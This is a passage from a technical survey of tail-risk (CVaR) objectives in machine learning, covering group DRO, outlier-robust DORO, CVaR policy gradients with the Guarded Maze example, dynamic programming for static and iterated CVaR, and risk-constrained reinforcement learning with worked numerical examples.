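Two kinds of regularisation made average training and group DRO produce different models. One was a penalty on large parameters, set to 10,000 times its usual strength on Waterbirds and 1,000 times on CelebA. Raising it did not help on MultiNLI. The other was early stopping, which ends training after a few passes through the data. A regularised network cannot fit every training example, so the training objective affects which ones it gets wrong. With the strong penalty on Waterbirds, average training classified only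 35.7% of the worst group's training examples correctly, while group DRO classified 97.5% correctly.

Those rows overstate group DRO's advantage, because the same regularisation made average training much worse. The last three rows are a fairer comparison, since each method had its own penalty and stopping time. Group DRO still led average training by 11 to 41 points, though it lost one to four points of average accuracy. Sampling every group equally often recovered most of that gain on the two image datasets but failed on MultiNLI.

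Small groups also lose more accuracy between training and testing. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the group's size and C is a constant to tune. In models trained with the strong penalty, this adjustment raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5% but lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.

None of these experiments tested CVaR without group labels. Even early stopping used the labels, because the tuned models stopped training when validation accuracy on the worst group was highest. The tail objectives that Levy and colleagues tested did help the worst classes without group labels, but they were tested on linear classifiers, which probably couldn't fit every training image.

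### Why the weights stop mattering

As a simple case of a model that can fit all its training data, suppose a linear model has two parameters, both starting at 0, and one training example with input (1, 2) and target 5. The gradient of the squared error is always a multiple of (1, 2), so training moves the parameters in a straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 2), where the prediction is 1 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 5. Giving the example ten times the weight makes the steps longer, but training still ends at (1, 2).

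*Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) proved the general version. If a linear model has more parameters than examples and no example's input is a linear combination of the others, gradient descent can change the parameters only by adding combinations of the training inputs. Exactly one such combination fits all the targets, so any reweighting that drives the squared error to zero ends at the same model, even if the example weights change throughout training. In a demonstration with six handwritten digits, five zeros and a one, average training, fixed group weights and group DRO all converged to the same 784 parameters.

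The outputs of reweighted and average-trained neural networks provably become arbitrarily close on every test input as the networks get wider. Weak regularisation does not keep them apart. If the training loss can still fall below ε, the outputs differ by at most about √ε, so a penalty has to worsen the training fit before it changes the model much. This agrees with the experiments on group DRO.

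Classification with the logarithmic loss works differently because the loss approaches zero only as the parameters grow without limit. In a linear model, the direction of the parameters converges to that of the hard-margin support vector machine, the plane with the largest distance to its nearest point, whatever the weights on the examples. Average training that runs long enough therefore approaches a worst-case solution.

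These theorems cover CVaR less clearly than the paper suggests. Most of them require every example's weight to settle at a positive value, but CVaR gives zero weight to examples whose loss is below the threshold. The basic result for linear models and squared error doesn't need this condition, as long as the average training loss goes to zero. The theorems also assume training to convergence and, for neural networks, enough width that the network behaves almost like a linear model. Zhai and colleagues accept that early stopping helps on some easy tasks, but they cite two 2021 benchmark studies in which methods of this kind did not beat average training by much on realistic data, even with early stopping.

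Besides regularisation, possible remedies include more training data or a better starting point, such as a network pretrained on a large dataset, both of which change where training ends. A developer can also change the loss, for example to require a larger margin on small classes. Another option is a loss that falls off more slowly for confident predictions, because the example weights then affect the final plane.

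### Randomised classifiers

The zero-one equivalence applies only to deterministic classifiers. Zhai and colleagues' boosting paper gives an example with five models that are each right in 90% of cases, and no case is misclassified by more than one of them. At α = 0.1, each model on its own has a CVaR of 1. If the system picks one of the five at random for each case, the average accuracy is still 90%, but no case has more than a 20% chance of an error, so the CVaR falls to 0.2.

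A deterministic majority vote of these five models would do better than randomising, because it would be right in every case. The 0.2 also depends on computing the CVaR over cases, where each case's loss is its probability of error. If the developer counts each decision separately, every loss is 0 or 1 again, 10% of decisions are wrong, and the CVaR is back to 1. Randomising spreads the errors over more people without reducing their number. This may be useful to a bank that doesn't want to reject the same applicants every time, but it doesn't help if each error is a disaster.

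To find a good set of models, Zhai and colleagues adapted boosting, a method that trains models in sequence with more weight on the examples that earlier ones got wrong:

1. Train a model for a short time on the average loss, as a common starting point.
2. Train the next model from there, drawing each example with a probability proportional to the exponential of the number of earlier models that misclassified it.
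3. Repeat until there are 50 or 100 models.
4. Choose the probability of using each model so that the CVaR on validation data is as small as possible. This is a linear programme.

Only the last step depends on α, so a developer can change α without training new models. If every round produces a model with a weighted error of at most g, a large enough set of these models has a training CVaR close to g or lower.

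The researchers tested the method with five runs on each of four datasets: COMPAS, a table of criminal defendants used to predict reoffending, and the image datasets CelebA, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. At small α, the test CVaR was much lower than that of a single average-trained model on all four. At large α, the method put almost all the probability on its first model, which was trained on the average loss, and its test CVaR was nearly equal to the single model's. The results appear only as graphs, so the exact gains are hard to determine. On the CIFAR datasets the average error rose, because the method gives up accuracy on easy examples. Training 30 models took three to six times as long as training one. The researchers also warn that people could exploit a randomised decision, for example by applying for a credit card repeatedly until they get it.

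### When the tail is full of mistakes

Tail training can also change the model for the worse. If 2% of the labels are wrong and the model predicts the true labels confidently, nearly all the mislabelled examples have high losses. At α = 0.05, they make up about 40% of the tail. The regularisation that keeps the tail loss above zero makes this more likely, because a network that cannot memorise the wrong labels still has a high loss on them.

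*DORO* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) compared average training with CVaR and χ² DRO on COMPAS, using 5,049 training examples and a small neural network. Both tail methods had lower average accuracy than average training, and lower accuracy on the worst of four overlapping groups defined by race and sex. Their accuracy also jumped up and down during training. Their losses fell steadily, so the optimiser did not cause these problems.

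The researchers then removed suspected outliers by training a model on the average loss, deleting the 200 examples with the highest losses, and repeating this five times. On the remaining 4,049 examples, the tail methods were stable and performed well. When the researchers flipped 20% of the labels in this set, average training performed only slightly worse, but the tail methods became much worse and unstable again. The label flipping is stronger evidence than the deletion because, as the researchers acknowledge, deleting the examples with the highest losses may remove genuinely hard cases along with errors.

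Their remedy, DORO, discards the fraction ε of each batch with the highest losses and applies the tail objective to the rest. In the earlier batch of eight, where the largest losses are 0.5, 2 and 4, setting ε = 1/8 removes the loss of 4, which lowers the CVaR at α = 0.25 from 3 to about 1.4. For the guarantee to hold, ε must be at least the true share of outliers, which the developer usually doesn't know. Zhai and colleagues report that DORO performs better and is more stable than plain DRO on COMPAS, CelebA and a collection of online comments.

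*Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) points out that DORO's algorithm has no convergence guarantee, that its filter can fail even at estimating a mean from contaminated data, and that its error bounds can be weaker than the best known ones. *Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory* (2024) adds a similar filter to a different form of DRO and proves that the influence of outliers disappears as the data grow, provided that filtering is enough to remove it. The estimator of Mulumudi and colleagues, which takes a median over blocks of data, has an error bound for contaminated data, but part of that error remains however much data the developer collects.

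Like the median over blocks, DORO can hide the rare disasters that matter most. Model B fails in 1% of cases, so setting ε = 0.01 would discard exactly those cases and lower the CVaR at α = 0.05 from 20 to 0. A high loss alone doesn't show whether the label or the model is wrong, so someone has to inspect the example.

### A check before tail training

A developer can find out fairly cheaply whether tail training has anything to offer:

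1. List the values that the loss on one case can take. If there are only two, work on the frequency of failures, or grade the failures by severity first.
2. Train an ordinary model and compute its CVaR on the training examples and on held-out ones. If it is close to zero on the first and large on the second, the problem is generalisation. Regularise more strongly or collect more data from the cases that fail, and compare objectives only once the training CVaR is clearly above zero.
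3. If the training CVaR is already large, read about 100 examples picked at random from the training tail. If 40 of them have wrong labels, correct the labels throughout the tail before training on it.
4. If the failures fall in groups that someone can name, sample those groups more often and tune this baseline as carefully as the tail objective. On Waterbirds, it came within four points of group DRO.

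## Reinforcement learning with a tail objective

In reinforcement learning, the policy's actions help determine which episodes occur, whereas in supervised learning the training examples stay the same as the model changes. Changing the policy therefore also changes the distribution of losses, and the developer needs to estimate how the policy affects the probability of a bad episode, usually without knowing how the environment works. An episode's loss is again the negative of its return, and the objective is static CVaR unless iterated CVaR is named.

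### The CVaR policy gradient

Policy gradient methods solve this problem for the average loss. They run a batch of episodes, then make the actions taken in bad episodes less likely and those taken in good episodes more likely. Tamar, Glassner and Mannor (2014), in *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling*, derived the equivalent for CVaR. In terms of losses, it is

gradient of CVaR(α) = E[ (L − VaR) × gradient of log p | L ≥ VaR ]

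where p is the probability of the episode under the current policy. This probability is a product of the policy's action probabilities and the environment's responses. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the environment's terms drop out of the gradient because they don't depend on the policy's parameters. The developer therefore needs no model of the environment.

The factor is L − VaR rather than L because the tail always contains the same fraction of episodes. If a change to the policy makes a disastrous episode slightly more likely, an equal amount of probability must leave the tail at its mild end, where the loss equals the VaR. The tail's total loss therefore rises in proportion to the difference between the two losses.

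One training step works as follows:

1. Run N episodes with the current policy and record the loss of each.
2. Sort the losses and keep the worst αN episodes. The smallest loss among them is the estimated VaR.
3. Subtract the VaR from the loss of each episode kept, and divide by αN.
4. Make the actions taken in each of these episodes less likely, in proportion to the result.

Suppose the five worst losses in a batch of 100 episodes are 40, 45, 50, 60 and 80, and α = 0.05. The VaR is 40, and the losses exceed it by 0, 5, 10, 20 and 40. The episode with a loss of 80 has twice as much influence as the one with a loss of 60, and the other 95 episodes have none.

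Tamar and colleagues prove that applying the ordinary policy gradient to the worst episodes without the subtraction gives the wrong gradient, however many episodes the developer runs. Suppose the developer gives every episode a bonus of 100. The bonus doesn't change how policies rank against each other, but it changes the worst loss in the batch from 80 to −20. Without the subtraction, the algorithm would now make the worst episodes more likely. Ordinary training doesn't have this problem because the effects of a constant bonus cancel out on average over all the episodes.

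The estimate is biased in small batches because the sample VaR is biased, but the bias shrinks at least as fast as 1/√N, where N is the batch size. Tamar and colleagues prove that gradient descent converges to a local optimum if returns vary continuously and the batches slowly grow.

"Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling" tested its method on Tetris, with α = 0.05 and 1,000 games per step. Clearing one, two, three or four lines at once scored 1, 4, 8 or 16 points, so a player could gain by building a deep well and filling it in one move. The CVaR-trained policy had a lower average score than a policy trained with an ordinary policy gradient, but a better average over its worst 5% of games. The largest difference was that the CVaR-trained policy avoided deep wells, which also make the stack higher. With α = 0.01 and 200 games per step, only two games per step are in the tail. In that setting,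 sampling bad games more often and reducing their weight to compensate made training converge more than twice as fast.

### The Guarded Maze

In Tetris, the method had the advantage of starting from a policy that could already play. *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) introduces a task, the Guarded Maze, on which the method fails completely. An agent starts in one corner of a small grid and has to reach a target. Each step adds 1 to its loss, up to a maximum of 32, and reaching the target subtracts 16. The short path crosses a zone where a guard is present in 20% of episodes. When the guard is present, crossing the zone adds a random amount to the loss, drawn from an exponential distribution with a mean of 32. The long path avoids the zone.

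The average payment on the short path is 0.2 × 32 = 6.4. In the worst 5% of episodes, the payment is above 32 × log 4, or about 44. When an exponential variable exceeds a threshold, the average excess equals its mean, here 32, so the CVaR of the payment is about 44 + 32 = 76. Judging by the results below, the long path takes about eight more steps. Eight is more than 6.4 and far less than 76, so the short path is better on average and the long path has the lower CVaR.

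| Training method | Average loss | CVaR at α = 0.05 | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary policy gradient | −4 | 63 | Takes the short path |
| CVaR policy gradient | 32 | 32 | Never reaches the target |
| CeSoR, Greenberg and colleagues' method | −2 | 7 | Takes the long path |

The CVaR policy gradient found a policy with a lower CVaR than the ordinary policy gradient did. Under this policy, the agent wanders until the penalties stop, which always gives a total penalty of 32. But the long path has a CVaR of 7, and the agent took that path in up to half of its training episodes.

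### Blindness to success

At the start of training, about 70% of episodes reached the target by the short path and about 10% by the long path. CVaR training soon made the short path less likely because the worst short-path episodes were very bad. The share of long-path episodes rose to about 50% in some batches. But the update uses only the worst 5% of each batch, which never included a long-path episode. Greenberg and colleagues call this blindness to success.

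After about ten steps, nearly every batch had a tail made up entirely of episodes that reached neither the guard nor the target. These episodes all had a loss of 32, so the VaR was also 32 and every excess was 0. The gradient vanished and the policy stopped improving.

Greenberg and colleagues say that a policy has a tail barrier of width β if the worst fraction β of its episodes all have the same loss. If β is larger than α, every episode in the tail has that loss, so a slightly better policy has the same CVaR. Similarly, under zero-one loss, error rates of 6% and 20% both give a CVaR of 1 at α = 0.05. In the maze, the barrier at one point covered about 90% of episodes. CVaR could not fall until fewer than 5% of episodes failed in this way, whereas every extra success would have lowered the average loss.

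Training can escape if a batch happens to contain fewer than αN episodes from the barrier, because the tail then includes some better ones. The theorem bounds the probability of this happening in n steps:

P(escape) ≤ n × e^(−2N(β − α)²)

With 400 episodes per batch, α = 0.05 and β = 0.25, a batch contains 100 barrier episodes on average. The tail is the worst 20 episodes, so it includes a non-barrier episode only if the batch has fewer than 20 barrier episodes. The probability of this happening at least once in a million steps is at most about one in 80 million. Larger batches lower this bound because the share of barrier episodes varies less.

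Tamar and colleagues' theory excludes tail barriers by assuming continuous returns. For discrete rewards, they suggest adding a little random noise to the total reward. At a tail barrier, this noise produces a gradient that makes failures less likely, but the gradient is proportional to the size of the noise, so noise too small to affect the results gives a very small gradient. A developer can detect a barrier by checking whether the losses in the tail of each batch are all identical.

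### Gradual α and harder conditions

Greenberg and colleagues' remedy, CeSoR, changes both the tail level and the conditions in which the agent trains. It starts with α = 1, which is ordinary training, and lowers α linearly to its target over the first 80% of training. While α is close to 1, no barrier can be wider than α, so the optimiser learns from successful episodes.

The other change separates bad luck from bad decisions. A high loss in the maze can come from an expensive guard or from wandering about, and the agent needs practice with expensive guards while still learning from its best responses to them. A sampler therefore chooses the conditions of most episodes:

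1. Run 20% of the batch under the true guard probability and average payment, and 80% under the sampler's current values.
2. Find roughly the worst fifth of the episodes and move the sampler's values to the averages among them.
3. Weight each episode by the true probability of its conditions divided by the sampler's probability, so that frequently sampled conditions do not count too much.
4. Update the policy with the weighted CVaR gradient at the current α.

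A sampler that drew episodes exactly from the tail would reduce the variance of the gradient to at most α times its former value, which would make up for the data that CVaR training discards. In practice, the reduction is smaller because real samplers only approximate the tail.

The agent needed both the sampler and the gradual α in the maze. With only the sampler, it failed in the same way as with the plain CVaR gradient. With only the gradual α, it learned the short path, probably because it had stopped trying the long path by the time α was low enough to make it avoid the guard. When α is above 0.2, the worst fraction α of short-path episodes includes all those with a guard, so the average payment over that fraction is 6.4/α. This exceeds the penalty for the long path's eight extra steps once α falls below roughly 0.8, about 50 training steps into a run of 250.

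Greenberg and colleagues credit the sampler with keeping the agent cautious while α is still high. But exact importance weights would cancel the oversampling of expensive guards on average, leaving the objective unchanged. Greenberg and colleagues limit the weights to between 1/5 and 5 for stability, which probably gives expensive guards more influence than they have in the true objective. The method may therefore work partly because of this approximation.

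CeSoR was also tested at α = 0.01 in two simulations. In one, a car follows an erratic driver who brakes hard in about 4% of episodes. CeSoR reduced the CVaR cost by 28% relative to the baselines, while the plain CVaR gradient had a higher CVaR cost than ordinary training. In the other, the policy rents servers for a website where demand suddenly peaks in about one episode out of 72. Ordinary training's policy usually ran four servers and CeSoR's ran five, and both added more during a peak. The CVaR gradient's policy kept eight running at all times. CeSoR's CVaR cost was 44% lower than that of ordinary training and 17% lower than that of the CVaR gradient, and its average cost was only 7% above that of ordinary training.

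The main restriction is that the developer must be able to control the training conditions. This is easy in a simulator with a few known parameters, but often impossible elsewhere.

### Learning from the other episodes

Later methods try to use all the episodes without controlling the environment. Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization*, start from the observation that an agent often needs caution in only a few situations. A driver on an empty motorway can drive as an average-minimising policy would. Their policy is a mixture:

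policy = w × adjustable policy + (1 − w) × average-minimising policy

The policy mixes an adjustable component with a second one, using a weight w that depends on the state. CVaR training adjusts w and the adjustable component, while an ordinary algorithm trains the second component on all stored episodes. Because the second component often reaches the goal, it also makes the tail of the return distribution less flat, and a flat tail makes the gradient vanish.

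In Luo and colleagues' version of the maze, one cell on the short path adds random noise to the reward, with a standard deviation of 30. The mixture learned to use the adjustable policy mostly near the start, where the two paths separate. The researchers gave it the average-minimising policy for this maze in advance, a considerable advantage. In two simulated robot tasks, the mixture had to learn both policies together. The agent using it moved away from a noisy region, while the agent trained with the CVaR gradient stayed near its starting point. The researchers note that they have not explored tasks where caution is needed almost everywhere.

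*Return Capping* (Mead and co-workers, 2025) proposes keeping every episode but capping its return. In terms of losses, the method replaces any loss L below a threshold η with η and minimises the average. The resulting loss is η + (L − η)+, so for a fixed η this has the same solution as the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula. The method can also divide this loss among the steps of an episode, with each step contributing the change in max(k, η), where k is the running total of the loss. Any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can then minimise the sum.

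The capped loss and the excess differ only by a constant, so the choice of threshold matters more than the cap itself. If η is 32, the VaR of an agent stuck on the maze's barrier, stuck episodes have an excess of 0 and the agent still learns nothing from them. The right η is the VaR of the best policy, which the developer doesn't know in advance. If that VaR is 5, a stuck episode has an excess of 27 and a typical long-path episode has none, so training favours the long path. *Return Capping* reports significant improvements over the CVaR gradient in several environments, but finds that results in some of them are sensitive to the minimum value allowed for the cap.

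Luo and Delage (2026), in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*, use the fact that CVaR is the average of VaR over all tail levels from 0 to α. They train a network to predict the quantiles of the remaining loss in each situation, using quantile regression on every episode. The policy then follows a weighted combination of the CVaR gradient and a gradient for VaR, which they compute in these steps:

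1. Draw a tail level at random between 0 and α, and look up the corresponding quantile of the episode's loss. This is the target.
2. After each action, subtract the loss just incurred from the target, and find which tail level the remainder corresponds to in the new situation.
3. Compare the target with the loss just incurred plus a randomly drawn quantile of the loss still to come. Make the action more likely if it tends to do better than the target and less likely if it tends to do worse.

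The researchers compared the methods over ten runs each, with only 20 episodes per update. In the noisy maze at α = 0.1, the CVaR gradient failed. Return capping reached high returns but did not always find the safe path, even though they gave it the correct threshold. The quantile method quickly settled on the safe path. In a lunar landing task at α = 0.2, where landing on the right adds noise to the reward, only the quantile method landed on the left almost every time. The mixture policy was only slightly better than the plain CVaR gradient.

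Luo and Delage reimplemented the competing methods with their own settings, and they acknowledge that the results may differ from the published ones. They also chose tasks where they could tell whether the agent was being cautious. In these tasks, a risky region adds noise whenever the agent enters it. This noise is much easier to learn about than a disaster that happens once in a thousand visits. It is not known whether the VaR part of the method converges from an arbitrary starting point. A developer can reduce the weight of that part to zero during training, which leaves the CVaR gradient and its guarantees.

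### A plan that the agent would abandon

The methods above search for a policy by trial and error. If the environment's probabilities are known, a developer can usually calculate the best policy by dynamic programming, which finds the best action in the last situations first and works backwards. This doesn't work directly for CVaR, because the best action in a situation can depend on what else might have happened.

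Suppose an agent flips a fair coin. If it lands tails, the episode ends with a loss of 0. If it lands heads, the agent chooses between a certain loss of 10 and a gamble that loses 20 with probability 0.4 and nothing otherwise. Let α = 0.5.

| When the agent evaluates the choice | CVaR of the certain loss | CVaR of the gamble | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the coin flip | 10 | 8 | Gamble |
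| After the coin lands heads | 10 | 16 | Certain loss |

Before the flip, the certain loss occurs in half of episodes, so the worst half averages 10. The gamble loses 20 in 20% of episodes, so its worst half averages 0.2 × 20/0.5 = 8. After heads, the gamble loses 20 in 40% of cases, so its worst half averages 0.4 × 20/0.5 = 16.

The agent's preference changes even though it has learned nothing new about the gamble. This is called time inconsistency. Before the flip, the tail at α = 0.5 includes every episode that lands heads, so the agent should compare the average losses after heads, which are 10 and 8. If the agent applies α = 0.5 again after heads, it considers only the worst half of those episodes.

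If the agent replans after heads with the same α, it always takes the certain loss. Its CVaR over whole episodes is then 10, compared with 8 under the original plan. A developer who cares about the worst half of all episodes should want the agent to keep to that plan, but someone who becomes responsible for the system only after heads may reasonably object.

### Adding a running threshold

Bäuerle and Ott showed in 2011 how to apply dynamic programming to static CVaR. For a fixed threshold η, minimising η + E[(L − η)+]/α is equivalent to minimising the expectation E[(L − η)+]. Dynamic programming can do this if the state includes how much of the threshold remains. This amount starts at η and falls by each loss as it occurs, and the agent is penalised at the end for any overshoot. The developer solves this problem for each starting η and chooses the η that gives the lowest value of the full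 expression.

In the coin example, the values are:

| Threshold η | Certain loss | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 8 |
| 10 | 10 | 14 |
| 20 | 20 | 20 |

The lowest value is 8, reached by taking the gamble with η = 0. After heads, the agent's threshold is still 0, so it minimises its average loss and follows the plan.

The best action can also depend on earlier losses. Suppose the threshold η is 10 and the agent must choose between a certain loss of 5 and a 20% chance of losing 20. If it has lost nothing so far, the certain loss stays within the threshold, while the gamble exceeds it by 2 on average. If it has already lost 10, the certain loss exceeds the threshold by 5 and the gamble by only 4 on average. A policy that depends only on the current situation cannot choose correctly in both cases. Tamar and colleagues acknowledged this limitation but used such policies, as did most later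 work on CVaR gradients, because they are simpler to learn.

The same method works for any spectral risk measure that averages a few CVaRs, such as the average of CVaR at 0.05 and at 0.01. Once the two thresholds in this example are fixed, the objective is the expected value of a function of the total loss, and the agent only has to track its running total. However, the search over starting thresholds becomes harder because it has one dimension for each CVaR in the average.

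The running threshold also has practical disadvantages. It can take any value, so even a problem with only a few states becomes continuous. The agent also receives no feedback until the episode ends, which makes learning slow.

### Dividing the tail between branches

In 2015, Chow and colleagues proposed an alternative that seemed to avoid these disadvantages. It uses the definition of CVaR as the average loss under the worst permitted reweighting. At each step, an imaginary adversary divides the weight of the tail among the possible next situations, and each gets its own tail level. The agent tracks this level, which always lies between 0 and 1. The method also seemed to give the best policies for every α at once, and many researchers adopted it.

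Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023), in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes*, proved that it can give the wrong answer, however finely the developer divides the range of tail levels. Their proof is a counterexample at α = 0.5. The coin flip shows the same problem if not landing heads costs 5 instead of 0. Let z be the share of the tail's weight that the adversary puts on heads. With a fair coin and α = 0.5, z can be anything from 0 to 1, and the tail level after heads is also z. The reweighted average losses are:

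| Weight on heads, z | Certain loss | Gamble | Smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 7 | 11 | 7 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 1 | 10 | 8 | 8 |

The true CVaR of each choice is the largest value in its column, 10 for the certain loss and 11 for the gamble, so the agent should take the certain loss. The dynamic programme instead finds the better action for each z and then takes the worst z. It returns a CVaR of 9, which no policy can achieve. At z = 0.8 the two actions tie, so the programme may choose the gamble, whose CVaR is 11.

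The error comes from the order of the decisions. CVaR requires the agent to choose a policy before the adversary chooses the weights, but the dynamic programme gives the agent the advantage of responding to the weights. Chow and colleagues had assumed that the order made no difference.

When the policy is fixed, the agent has no response to choose, and Hau and colleagues confirm that the decomposition gives the correct CVaR. They suggest that this is why the mistake went unnoticed. A developer can therefore still use the decomposition to evaluate a finished policy, and if the result is higher than the value the programme reported, the reported value was wrong. The mistake does not affect the running-threshold method, which has no adversary. VaR has no adversary either, and Hau and colleagues prove that a decomposition by tail level works for it. This result led to Luo and Delage's quantile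 method.

One of the algorithms that relied on the faulty result plans the motion of automated vehicles. The error is a particular problem in safety work because the reported CVaR is too optimistic.

### CVaR at every step

Iterated CVaR applies CVaR again at every step. This changes the objective but avoids time inconsistency, so ordinary dynamic programming works. If the coin lands heads in the original example, the agent chooses the certain loss of 10 over the gamble, which it values at 16. Before the flip, the worst half of outcomes has a value of 10, and the agent never switches from this plan.

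The drawback is that α no longer has a simple meaning. The iterated value of the gamble is 16, the average over the worst 25% of episodes, because the objective takes the worst half of the coin flip and then the worst half of the gamble. In a longer problem with several branches, the objective generally doesn't correspond to any single fraction of episodes. A developer also can't compare the iterated value directly with the losses on a test set of whole episodes.

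Iterated CVaR suits a system whose every decision must be defensible when it is made, for example because a new operator can take over at any point. Static CVaR suits a developer who is accountable for results over many complete episodes. The static objective requires the agent to keep its running threshold, since an agent that plans afresh at each step gets neither benefit.

### Learning the whole distribution of losses

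Distributional reinforcement learning estimates the distribution of the remaining loss for every situation and action, while ordinary methods estimate only its average. A common version, QR-DQN, stores the distribution as a set of quantiles and learns them by quantile regression. Choosing the action with the lowest CVaR in each situation then seems an easy way to make the agent cautious.

But this method applies the same α at every step. After heads in the original coin example, an agent using it would choose the certain loss and have a static CVaR of 10 instead of 8. The method doesn't reliably minimise iterated CVaR either, because it compares whole distributions of remaining losses instead of applying CVaR repeatedly. Luo and colleagues report that Lim and Malik proved in 2022, with counterexamples, that it can miss the best policy under both objectives.

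In Lim and Malik's alternative, the agent keeps a running threshold and chooses the action with the smallest average overshoot. If the best static policy exists and is unique, an agent that already follows it will keep doing so, but an agent that starts with a different policy is not guaranteed to find it. In Luo and colleagues' lunar landing experiment at α = 0.1, neither rule produced a reasonable policy.

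Distributional methods are also prone to blindness to success. Greenberg and colleagues trained three versions of QR-DQN in the Guarded Maze:

| Version | Average loss | CVaR at α = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Minimises the average loss | −3 | 73 |
| Uses CVaR to choose actions only after training | 32 | 39 |
| Uses CVaR to choose actions during training as well | 32 | 32 |

The last version had the same average loss and CVaR as the failed CVaR policy gradient. The version that used CVaR only after training did worse because its learned distributions were for a different policy, one that would minimise the average loss from then on. A more detailed estimate of the tail doesn't help if the agent rarely tries the actions that would reduce the tail losses.

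## Limiting the tail of a separate cost

The methods so far combine everything that can go wrong into a single loss. A delivery robot that minimises the CVaR of that loss becomes cautious about late parcels as well as collisions. A developer who wants caution only about collisions can measure them separately, as a cost, and train the robot to maximise its average reward while keeping the cost under a limit.

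### Constrained Markov decision processes

The standard model for this is the constrained Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a distribution of starting states. Every step yields a reward, which measures performance, and a cost, which measures harm. If R and C are the total reward and cost of an episode and b is the limit, the usual problem is

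maximise E[R] subject to E[C] ≤ b

A developer could instead subtract a fixed penalty from the reward for each unit of cost, but would have to guess its size. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, warn that tuning the penalty may cost too much, while a guess may give an unsafe policy or one that never learns the task. Lagrangian methods adjust the penalty during training. The agent maximises

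E[R] − λ × (E[C] − b)

where λ, the Lagrange multiplier, is the amount of reward worth giving up to avoid one unit of cost. After each batch of episodes, the algorithm updates it:

λ ← max(0, λ + step size × (average cost − b))

Suppose the limit is 25, λ is 0.5 and the step size is 0.01. If the latest batch has an average cost of 40, λ rises by 0.01 × 15 to 0.65, and the next policy update gives cost more weight. If the average cost then drops to 15, λ falls by 0.01 × 10 to 0.55. λ settles when the average cost equals the limit, or at 0 if the agent stays under the limit without any penalty. Safe RLHF, a method for training language models, uses the same kind of multiplier to balance helpfulness against harm.

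### What each kind of limit guarantees

A policy that costs 0 in 99 episodes out of 100 and 100 in the other has an average cost of 1, so it satisfies a limit of 1 on the average. Its costs match the losses of model B, so its CVaR at α = 0.05 is 20. When costs are never negative, a limit of b on the average guarantees only that the CVaR is at most b/α, and this policy's CVaR equals that bound. A limit on the average also doesn't control how often episodes exceed it. A policy that costs 1.01 in 99 episodes out of 100 and 0 in the other exceeds a limit of 1 in 99% of episodes, but its average is still below 1.

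The alternatives are to limit the probability that an episode's cost C exceeds b, to limit the CVaR of C, or to use a bound based on the mean μ and standard deviation σ of C. The last option uses Cantelli's inequality, by which the probability that C is at least x > 0 above its mean is at most σ²/(σ² + x²) for any distribution with finite variance. Setting x = b − μ, requiring the bound to be at most α and rearranging gives μ + σ√(1/α − 1) ≤ b.

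The table compares the four at α = 0.05. The third column shows the smallest limit that would be satisfied by the policy whose cost is 100 in one episode out of 100. The last column shows how, according to Tangri and Calliess, the relative variance of the estimate (its variance divided by the square of the true value) depends on the number of episodes N. In that column, p is the share of episodes over the limit and f is the share with any cost.

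| Constraint | Condition | Smallest limit met | Guarantee | Relative variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | E[C] ≤ b | 1 | The average only | 1/(fN) |
| Probability | P(C > b) ≤ α | 0 | How often C exceeds b, but not by how much | 1/(pN) |
| CVaR | CVaR(α) ≤ b | 20 | How often C exceeds b, and the average of the worst α | 1/(αN) |
| Cantelli | μ + σ√(1/α − 1) ≤ b | 44 | The CVaR guarantee for every distribution with this μ and σ | 1/(fN) |

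A CVaR limit implies the probability limit because every cost in the tail is at least the VaR:

VaR(α) ≤ CVaR(α) ≤ b

P(C > b) ≤ P(C > VaR(α)) ≤ α

A policy whose CVaR equals the cost limit b usually exceeds b in a fraction of episodes well below α. If costs beyond the VaR have an exponential tail, that fraction is α/e, or 1.8% at α = 0.05. Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya (2026), in *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic*, state this result with 1 − α in place of α, which doesn't match their definition of the tail.

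The Cantelli limit is estimated with the least noise when most episodes have some cost, such as energy use, because every episode then contributes to the mean and variance. This advantage disappears for rare disasters. If only one episode in 100 has any cost (f = 0.01), the variance estimate depends on that one episode.

### The four limits in training

Tangri and Calliess trained agents to exceed a cost limit in at most 2% of episodes. They used three tasks, rewritten from existing benchmarks to run faster, with 30 random seeds each. In EcoAnt, a four-legged robot has a limited battery. In PointGoal, a robot steers around hazards to a target. In IcyLake, an agent crosses a small grid with icy cells. The percentages are the average share of episodes that exceeded the limit in the second half of training.

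| Constraint | EcoAnt, over limit | EcoAnt, reward | PointGoal, over limit | PointGoal, reward | IcyLake, over limit | IcyLake, reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.4% | 1,321 | 51.2% | 69.0 | 30.8% | 1.00 |
| Probability | 3.0% | 203 | 6.0% | 12.1 | 4.1% | 0.96 |
| CVaR | 3.8% | 123 | 1.5% | 6.4 | 2.0% | 0.93 |
| Cantelli | 0.2% | 81 | 1.1% | 4.0 | 1.6% | 0.67 |

In theory, the CVaR limit is stricter than the probability limit, but on EcoAnt the CVaR method exceeded the cost limit more often than the probability method, and none of its 30 runs met the 2% target. A second CVaR method, which used a Lagrange multiplier, exceeded the cost limit in 35% of IcyLake episodes, more than the agent with no constraint. With α = 0.02, a batch of 100 episodes has only two in the tail, so errors in estimating CVaR can outweigh the benefit of the stricter limit.

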